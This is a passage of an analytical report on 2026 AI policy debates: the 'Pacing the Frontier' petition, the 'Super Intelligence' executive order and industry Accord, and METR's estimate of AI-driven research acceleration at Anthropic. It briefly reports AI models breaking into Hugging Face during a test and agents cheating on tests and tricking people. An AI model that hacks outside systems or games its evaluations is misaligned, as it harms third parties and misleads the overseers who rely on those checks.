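Finally, they complained that headlines such as *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) blamed the technology and so excused the company, which in their view had failed at basic security. The word "rogue" does not appear in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI did choose to run the test with safeguards off, behind a barrier with a hole in it. But nobody had told the models to steal from another company. A better barrier would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the models would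 try to do, and OpenAI concluded that it needed to work on both.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier". Unlike the two open letters of 2023, it named a mechanism, the automation of AI research. The signers wrote that leading companies believed they might be close to achieving this, and warned of "a real risk" that AI would then improve too fast for people to understand or control. Because competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

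The petition does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this explained why so many people could sign it. Preparing to intervene is less controversial than intervening, and "pacing" sounds milder than "pause". The signers did not agree about much else. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that there should be a plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao compared the coming intelligence explosion to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction".

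Some headlines dropped the distinction between asking the government to slow AI and asking for a way to slow it. The headline of Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* is wrong, though the article describes tools for slowing AI if necessary. OECD's *AI Industry Employees Petition US Government to Slow AI Development* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, makes the same mistake in its title, but its AI-written summary describes the request correctly. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* kept the words "a way to". The Decoder also reported that the text called for neither a stop nor a pause. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Fortune, 2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

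The petition was at least partly a statement by the companies, though words like "insiders" and "workers" made it sound like a message from employees that their bosses might not want to hear. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

It also didn't represent most of the companies' staff. By one count that thezvi quoted, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI lab. These percentages are based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn, which include many people who don't work on AI models. Senior researchers signed at a higher rate.

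The petition drew criticism from opposite directions. Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, thought it was "softpedaling". He objected that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the end of humanity, and that readers would probably think of hacking when many signers meant the end of humanity. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said, "It is their company. They could just stop." Meta's chief scientist had just signed the petition, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained on the day of publication that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

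Sinofsky's remark is less decisive than it sounds. A company that stopped alone would lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and AI might advance almost as fast without it. Its leaders could therefore sincerely want a limit on every company while still keeping up with their rivals. But OpenAI and Anthropic set much of the pace, so either could slow AI development somewhat by slowing its own work.

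### Politicians respond to the hacks

Three documents show what people in American politics took from the summer. On 10 August, 19 members of the House of Representatives wrote to the Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California told the labs to agree immediately on a common pace that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). The longest of the three, with 23 proposals, came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy.

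| Document | Main evidence of danger | Discusses self-improvement? | What it proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar and colleagues' letter | Hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models; job losses | No | Hearings with company heads |
| Bores and colleagues' statement | Agents that cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people | No | An agreement among the labs |
| IFP's report | Growing automation of AI research, with the hacks as a sign of weak control | Yes, throughout | Federal preparations for "pacing" |

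The elected politicians cited events that had already happened. In their letter, Casar and colleagues described the hacks as a possible "canary in the coal mine" and complained that Anthropic had failed for months to notice three incidents involving its own models. The one prediction they repeated from AI executives was about mass unemployment. The hacks alone would have been reason enough for the letter, and nothing in it suggests that Anthropic's essay or Altman's podcast influenced it.

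The state legislators' statement shows more influence from the companies, at least in its vocabulary. They wanted initiatives to "pace the frontier of AI development", a phrase that almost certainly comes from the petition five weeks earlier. But they left out the word "automated", and with it the idea that AI research might speed itself up. The phrase spread faster than the argument behind it, and von der Leyen used "pace the frontier" two weeks later.

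The labs' employees had asked the government to make a slowdown possible, because competition prevented the labs from arranging one. The legislators instead asked the labs to arrange it themselves, because government was too slow. Each side had a sensible reason for wanting the other to act, and the title of Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the situation well.

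IFP examined the petition's argument and found evidence that AI companies were automating more of their research, but much less evidence about how far this would speed up progress or how dangerous it would be. It called "pacing" vague and proposed a definition in which the government would identify which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading the use of existing AI. Under this definition, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

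Most of IFP's proposed preparations would be useful even if research never became fully automated. The government's AI testing centre, for example, would get at least $84 million a year, and officials would work with industry on a data centre whose activity outsiders could verify. American and Chinese officials would use their existing talks to draft guidelines on rapid gains in AI. IFP also wanted tighter controls on chip exports to extend America's lead and so give the country more time to manage the risks. Aschenbrenner made the same argument in 2024, and Chinese officials still have reason to dislike it.

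The report shows that the companies' warning about self-improvement reached people who write policy, though a think tank's proposals are far from becoming law. Congressman Ted Lieu connected the petition with a "kill-switch" bill, according to The Next Web. Private conversations may have mattered more, though they leave fewer traces than open letters. Altman said he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow down, and Anthropic planned to discuss self-improvement with lawmakers.

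### On the eve

On 30 November, the anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The same day, Amodei published an essay calling for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also announced that Anthropic would postpone the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks and, from then on, wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

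Altman returned to the singularity in a podcast released on 6 December. The hosts included Ben Horowitz, who co-founded his investment firm with Marc Andreessen, who wrote the manifesto for faster technology. Altman called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist", but said his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without harming people was "not super-high". He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, but did not think they had to last forever, because he expected people to become smarter too.

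In December, Altman also said that the San Francisco crowd was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". He had said in June 2025 that humanity was past the event horizon, and in July 2026 that it was in the singularity. This inconsistency supports Gary Marcus's complaint, made that summer, that none of the executives announcing a singularity had defined the word. It does little to weaken Altman's case for limits, which does not depend on the word.

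The coverage differed over who should impose the limits. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted Altman as wanting "common limits" and explained that the labs should agree on them. Newsweek's version of the same sentence omits the word "common". *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) said that governments would need to set a limit. Each article thus told its readers about only one of two very different policies, a cap negotiated by companies or one enforced by a government.

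### Do the companies gain from their own warnings?

Many critics doubted that the companies meant what they wrote. Their suspicions fall into several kinds, which need different evidence.

One explanation for the warnings is that they are good marketing. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion, published its June essay days after filing confidentially for a stock market flotation. A company that says its product may soon be able to build its own successor is also telling investors that the product is extraordinary. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding the "'recursive self-improvement' hype train". The timing fits this explanation, but Anthropic was raising money or preparing to sell shares for much of the year, so a sincere warning could easily have come at the same time.

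Another explanation is that the warnings keep out competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", which the company denies. Large companies can often afford to comply with rules that small ones cannot. But the petition concerned automated frontier research, which very few companies can do. Rules that covered only this research would not affect most start-ups and would most restrict the companies that asked for them. A new company trying to catch up with the leaders would have more reason to complain.

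In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accused technology's "prophets" of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who could keep it safe. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argued that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. His main example was the response to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who left Anthropic because he thought the company and OpenAI were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10%. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that this estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thought journalists should have asked where such numbers came from.

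Ball's subtitle calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself", but his own examples count against that. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book and the warnings of Stephen Hawking, and neither man was selling an AI model. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Good and Vinge had described runaway machines decades before any of these companies existed. The industry has certainly spread the story and probably made it more respectable, but it did not invent it. Coxon is also an odd example of commercial motives, since he gave up a job at one of the most valuable companies in the world.

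The remaining charge is hypocrisy, and some who make it take the danger very seriously. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone". OpenAI's record is similarly mixed. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab could responsibly go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", within days of the company releasing a model it promoted as a "generational leap".

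The companies' defenders can answer that a company loses something by holding back, so one that asks for restraint probably means it. The strength of this argument depends on how much the company stands to lose. Anthropic gave up very little when it offered in June to pause if everyone else did, because hardly anybody expected the others to agree. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that he did not think the call was genuine. Postponing a training run by six weeks while competitors carry on is a real sacrifice, though a modest one, and part of the purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft, which Anthropic would want in any case. OpenAI probably lost something too by pausing training after the break-in. Its disclosure of the break-in is weaker evidence of good faith, because Hugging Face had already made the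 intrusion public and reported it to the police.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a stricter test in June, in a thread that Willison (2026) reposted. He argued that if the lab with the best model wants the frontier to slow down, it should let everyone else use that model but stop using it for its own frontier research. Howard didn't want a slowdown and was only asking Anthropic to be consistent. In December, Altman said limits on self-improvement mattered more to him than letting everybody use a model before OpenAI used it for automated research. Anthropic's new waiting period, which lasts 14 days at a time, comes closer to Howard's rule.

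## The US government adopts the term "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that requires federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The same day, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary safety commitments. The order applies the term to every kind of AI, and the Accord is mainly about hacking, weapons and auditors. But until then the term had mostly meant machines far more capable than the best humans, so anyone who saw only the titles could conclude that the government now believed in the singularity.

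### A new name with the old definition

The White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) covers the executive branch's letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies must use the new terms and "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old ones, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), an online log tracking the change. The order sets no deadline, and documents already issued keep their titles.

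A president can't rewrite laws that Congress has passed, so the order takes its definition of Super Intelligence from an existing law on artificial intelligence. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey therefore calls the immediate change linguistic. The law firm Arnold & Porter also concluded in November that the order had not changed the legal definition.

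The borrowed definition could still change. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and any changes to laws that already mention AI. On 6 December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) still gave the borrowed definition.

The stated reasons for the new name are flattering. In the passages Giella quotes, the order credits American innovators with systems that "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and create "limitless opportunities" for the public. On 4 December, Trump explained, "It's not artificial, it's super." He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful, the closest any of these reasons comes to a warning.

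### When a spam filter is Super Intelligence

The order's reasons concern "today's frontier systems", but the definition it borrows also covers a lot of simple software that people wouldn't call superintelligent. A spam filter counts as Super Intelligence under this definition because it predicts which messages are junk and decides where to put them, in pursuit of an objective that people chose.

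The statute's definition covers systems with "human-defined objectives". This fits spam filters better than the superintelligence Bostrom feared, which would pursue goals that nobody had meant to give it. A lawyer could argue that the definition still covers such a machine because it would have started with an objective from its makers, but a spam filter fits without that argument.

The term's double meaning causes problems for anyone who wants to regulate the more dangerous kind. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He presumably meant machines that surpass people, but as the order uses the term, his ban would also cover the software that protects federal email. Congress could avoid the problem by defining its terms. Representative Ted Lieu promised that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language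 model close to, or past, "the high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded to Trump with his own executive order, which keeps state agencies using the term "artificial intelligence".

Dickey expects that organisations will have to work with both terms. A company might receive a federal document about SI while its contracts, its policies and the laws it must follow still refer to AI. The two terms may cover the same systems in one setting and different ones in another, so replacing every "AI" with "SI" would not solve the problem.

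The order also makes it harder to study how ideas about AI spread. State legislators chose to borrow "pace the frontier" from the AI workers' petition, so their use of the phrase was good evidence of the petition's influence. A federal report may use "Super Intelligence" only because the order requires it.

Older policies now appear under the new name too. According to Inside the Suits, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order referred to the previous administration's "SI policies" and to a "National Super Intelligence Policy Framework" from March 2026. In June, the accounting firm EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026) had called the March document the National AI Legislative Framework. A historian looking for the first federal policy on superintelligence could easily find one that was written about AI in general.

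### Agencies comply, and reporters mostly don't

On 2 October, the government's website AI.gov used "AI" 45 times and never used "Super Intelligence". By 29 October, its title was SI.gov and "AI" no longer appeared on the page. The White House menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", although Inside the Suits found that it still contained one "AI.Gov" link.

Other agencies adopted the term less thoroughly. Giella found that the State Department described Pax Silica, a project to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", then used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but half of the 12 projects it listed from one of its offices had "AI" in their names. One of them, AI-extended Interfacial Separations, also takes the first letter of its acronym,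 AXIS, from "AI".

Reporters were free to ignore the order. In *'Super Intelligence'*, published in Defense One six days before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026) explained that Trump was rebranding AI with "an existing term of art". The Next Web ran *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) under a headline that began "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology", a reference to Trump's earlier renamings. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026), published by Fox Business, put the new name in quotation marks but also used "SI accord" in the same headline.

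The order writes the term as two capitalised words, while researchers and companies usually write "superintelligence" as one. Some reports dropped this distinction, which is the only visible difference between the two meanings. Giella explains it, but her headline and her account of the order use the single word, as does the summary above Dickey's article. A reader could conclude that the government had declared today's AI superintelligent in the researchers' sense. The order's description of the improving systems as "a new era of Super Intelligence" encourages that reading, but its definition doesn't require any system to be better than a person at anything.

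Trump wanted the press to switch too. He called people "the enemy" if they still said "artificial intelligence", and on 27 October asked when the Wall Street Journal would adopt "SI". When he used the term on CBS's 60 Minutes in November, the interviewer and the network's transcript kept using "AI". Some businessmen adopted the term sooner. Michael Dell advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the order, and Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as".

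### Four layers of control

Trump published the Accord on his social network, Truth Social. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, warned readers that "super intelligence" in the Accord's title meant AI broadly (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Trump signed the Accord, along with Amodei for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Sundar Pichai for Google. Trump called it "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it.

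Each company promised "four layers of controls and audits". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a news agency report, describes them most fully. On 3 December, officials and company leaders set dates for all four layers.

| Layer | What each company promised | Date announced in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment in training and use, and stop them hacking other systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
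| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Team in place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Let an independent outsider assess the controls | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company acts on them | Reviews in January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported the January dates for standards and board reviews. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* listed SpaceX where the Accord listed xAI; Musk runs both companies. Because the auditors are due a month before the standards, an auditor hired in December will have to start without an agreed minimum to measure a company against, though early auditors might help write a better one.

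The Accord is more specific than many voluntary pledges, and it covers training as well as products on sale. Covering training matters for self-improvement because a company would probably use an automated researcher internally before selling it. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the terms reported by webindia123 send the findings to the company's board without requiring disclosure to the government or the public. The companies would "meet on a regular basis" to update safety standards, and the Accord leaves open whether Congress should later turn the steps into law.

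On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the Accord requires might have produced the same warnings. The board committee is the more useful addition, provided its members are willing to overrule the executives.

In Axios, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". David Sacks seemed to treat it as more final, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In December, Semafor still called the Accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

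### The two interventions of June

Trump had already signed an order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order established a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials were to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities" in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered by the scheme.

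The order is mostly about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to defend military and civilian networks, find and repair software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. It also mentions protecting American technology from theft by "adversaries" and maintaining "global AI dominance", but it doesn't name China or mention AI that improves itself. A model that was very good at designing its successor but mediocre at hacking would not qualify for early review, though both skills depend on programming and may well develop together.

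Commercial concerns also shaped the order. According to EY, the administration shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and industry objected that it might hold back innovation. The final order cut the government's time with each model to 30 days, from 90 in one draft. Defense One headlined its report *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order also rules out using its early-access section to create a mandatory licence, though some opponents still feared that a voluntary review would become compulsory.

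On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. The promise not to require licences applied only to the section on early access and did not limit the Commerce Department's existing powers.

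The use of export controls does not by itself show why officials wanted the model withdrawn. These controls are meant to keep technology from foreign countries, which suggests rivalry with China or fear of some other foreign user. But officials with a different motive, such as worry about hacking, would also have needed a legal power to act. Politics may have mattered too, since Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman".

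### Did singularity talk move policy?

The wording of the four decisions gives little support to the idea that fear of an intelligence explosion was driving them.

| Decision | Cyber risk | Rivalry | Self-improvement | Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-access order, 2 June | The main reason, and the test for which models count | Theft by "adversaries"; American dominance | Not mentioned | Avoiding burdensome rules |
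| Action against Anthropic, 12 June | Unclear | Suggested by the use of export controls | Unclear | Unclear |
| Naming order, 29 September | Not a stated reason | Praise for American innovators | Not a stated reason | "Limitless opportunities" |
| Accord, 29 September | Hacking by models, alongside biological and chemical threats | Not among the reported terms | Not named, though companies must monitor alignment in training | Trust of customers and the public |

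The companies' summer warnings could not have caused the early-access order, because Trump signed it two days before Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement and seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Older warnings could have reached the order's drafters, but the growing ability of models to find and exploit software flaws is enough to explain what they wrote.

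The naming order is the clearest case of influence, though only on vocabulary. Trump adopted a word that philosophers and AI companies had made familiar. He kept its sense of something momentous but dropped the requirement that the machine be smarter than people. He said he liked the sound of the word, and that may be the only reason he chose it. The order doesn't require any agency to prepare for machines that are smarter than people.

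The Accord is harder to judge. Webindia123 reports that the White House meeting followed suggestions from technology executives that they should slow frontier development or risk losing control, while Basu presents the agreement as Washington's response to a run of safety failures. Both accounts could be true. The executives' warnings may have helped bring about the meeting, but the reported terms do not slow development, limit automated research or prepare for a pause. They do include a promise to stop models hacking in "unintended ways", and the summer's break-ins would have been reason enough for that.

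Outside audits had also been proposed already. EY's briefing describes a bipartisan draft bill, released in the House the same week as the June order, that would require third-party audits of frontier developers. The companies may have preferred their own promise to a law written by others. They also had investors to reassure. Basu notes that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, reported that week, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

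*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump told CBS in November that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they didn't leave the country "in a deep second position", so the race with China still limited how much caution he would accept.

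The June order classifies the tests of models' hacking skills, so outsiders can't check whether officials also measure how well a model does AI research. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Any evidence that worries about self-improvement affected which models the government held back would be in this undisclosed material.

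## The dispute over whether AI is speeding up its own development

By the autumn of 2026, executives and lab employees had repeatedly warned that AI might soon speed up its own development, but they had given outsiders little evidence to check. On 5 November METR, which tests AI systems, published an estimate based on data from inside Anthropic. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind had reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Both findings can be true, because they relied on different measures and the two companies may well have been progressing at different speeds.

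### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to study its records while preparing to sell shares to the public, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI at work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. They did see test results for those models and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was helping.

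METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. A more serious limitation is that Anthropic could remove anything confidential before publication. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose which conclusions depended on redacted evidence, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

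### What "twice as fast" means

The main evidence METR could publish is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch's index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number. Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set that includes the company's internal tests.

METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

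When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later climb look steeper than it was, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. The 1.4 is probably a better measure than the 1.9 of whether the whole industry has sped up.

People who judged progress by the products on sale had reason to be more doubtful than METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump at the Mythos model and little other change of pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that reading much harder to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

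AECI covers "well-specified" tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. A model could improve twice as fast at such tasks without improving twice as fast at choosing a research topic or running a project. The claim that the pace of progress doubled also assumes that a point gained in 2026 represents as much added ability as a point gained in 2024, but a point on the index is not a fixed amount of ability. Another index might show a different change in pace.

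### More chips, better training or AI?

The obvious rival explanation was that the computing power Anthropic put into its models had begun to grow faster. Steady growth could not explain the acceleration, because it had gone on for years and was already part of the old rate of progress. METR examined the company's data on training compute, the computing power used to produce a model, and was confident that faster growth in it had not caused the acceleration.

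METR then guessed that AI was responsible for "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration under way in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. Ajeya Cotra writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the reasons for this judgement. She works at METR but took no part in the project and did not see the unredacted version, so she could not trace how METR got from the evidence to the 80% figure.

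The 80% is AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's rate of progress, not its share of the company's research. If the rate doubled, AI's contribution would equal 0.8 times the old rate, and without it Anthropic would still have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is too high. Besides training compute, a lab needs R&D compute, the chips used to test ideas. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more of these chips. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by R&D compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs triple, progress also triples, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which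 fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. However, his argument relies on Anthropic's incentive to buy chips, which is weaker evidence than a record of buying them.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, raises a different challenge. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models show a similar speedup in late 2025 but not in 2024. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from the same training method a year later. Epoch also found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models.

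METR accepts part of this, since it allows for other causes in late 2025. The disagreement is about why the faster pace continued. OpenAI's progress followed a steeper straight line after 2024, so a faster rate can persist for a long time without AI helping with the research. If AI is now driving Anthropic's progress, and each better model helps more than the last, the line should keep getting steeper. Another year of scores would make it much easier to tell the two explanations apart.

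### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two.

AI progress comes from both bigger training runs and better software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Better software requires both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips grows no faster than before, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises her estimate of the required labour gain to roughly 10 times, because a lab that moves faster also uses up easy ideas faster.

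She compares this to a bubble in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from their internal models, which she finds a surprisingly good match.

Cotra's result depends on her assumption about chips. If the number of chips for experiments also tripled, as Tadepalli's argument would allow, tripling labour would be enough to triple software progress, whereas Cotra's formula requires a ninefold increase in labour. Staff reports add little support either. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it noted that research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

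Other estimates from 2026 are much lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, put the speed-up in engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 some months later. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that each line of code was as good and as concise as before, which may not be true of AI-written code, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. AI models also improved over the year, so some of the spread between 1.6 and 12 may be real change. The rest comes from measuring different things, since a person who writes code much faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to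 finish.

### A company rule with a threshold of two

Anthropic had already made a twofold speed-up a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly dangerous models. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI rather than extra computing power is a plausible cause.

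In its public risk report that August, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, contrasts this with the private version of the report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it.

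METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra thinks it had already met.

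No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2 when the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3. A legislator writing a similar threshold into law would need to specify what a company must do when the plausible range includes values on both sides of the threshold, because otherwise the company can decide for itself whether it has crossed it.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and a different set of yardsticks

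Google DeepMind examined its own progress in October 2026 and found no significant acceleration, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Scores on the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

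Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief now that Demis Hassabis has given up day-to-day control, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. He may have meant ordinary help from AI, or something may have changed in the intervening weeks, but the two statements are compatible even if neither explanation holds. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep the same pace. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in every recent gain, without increasing the pace.

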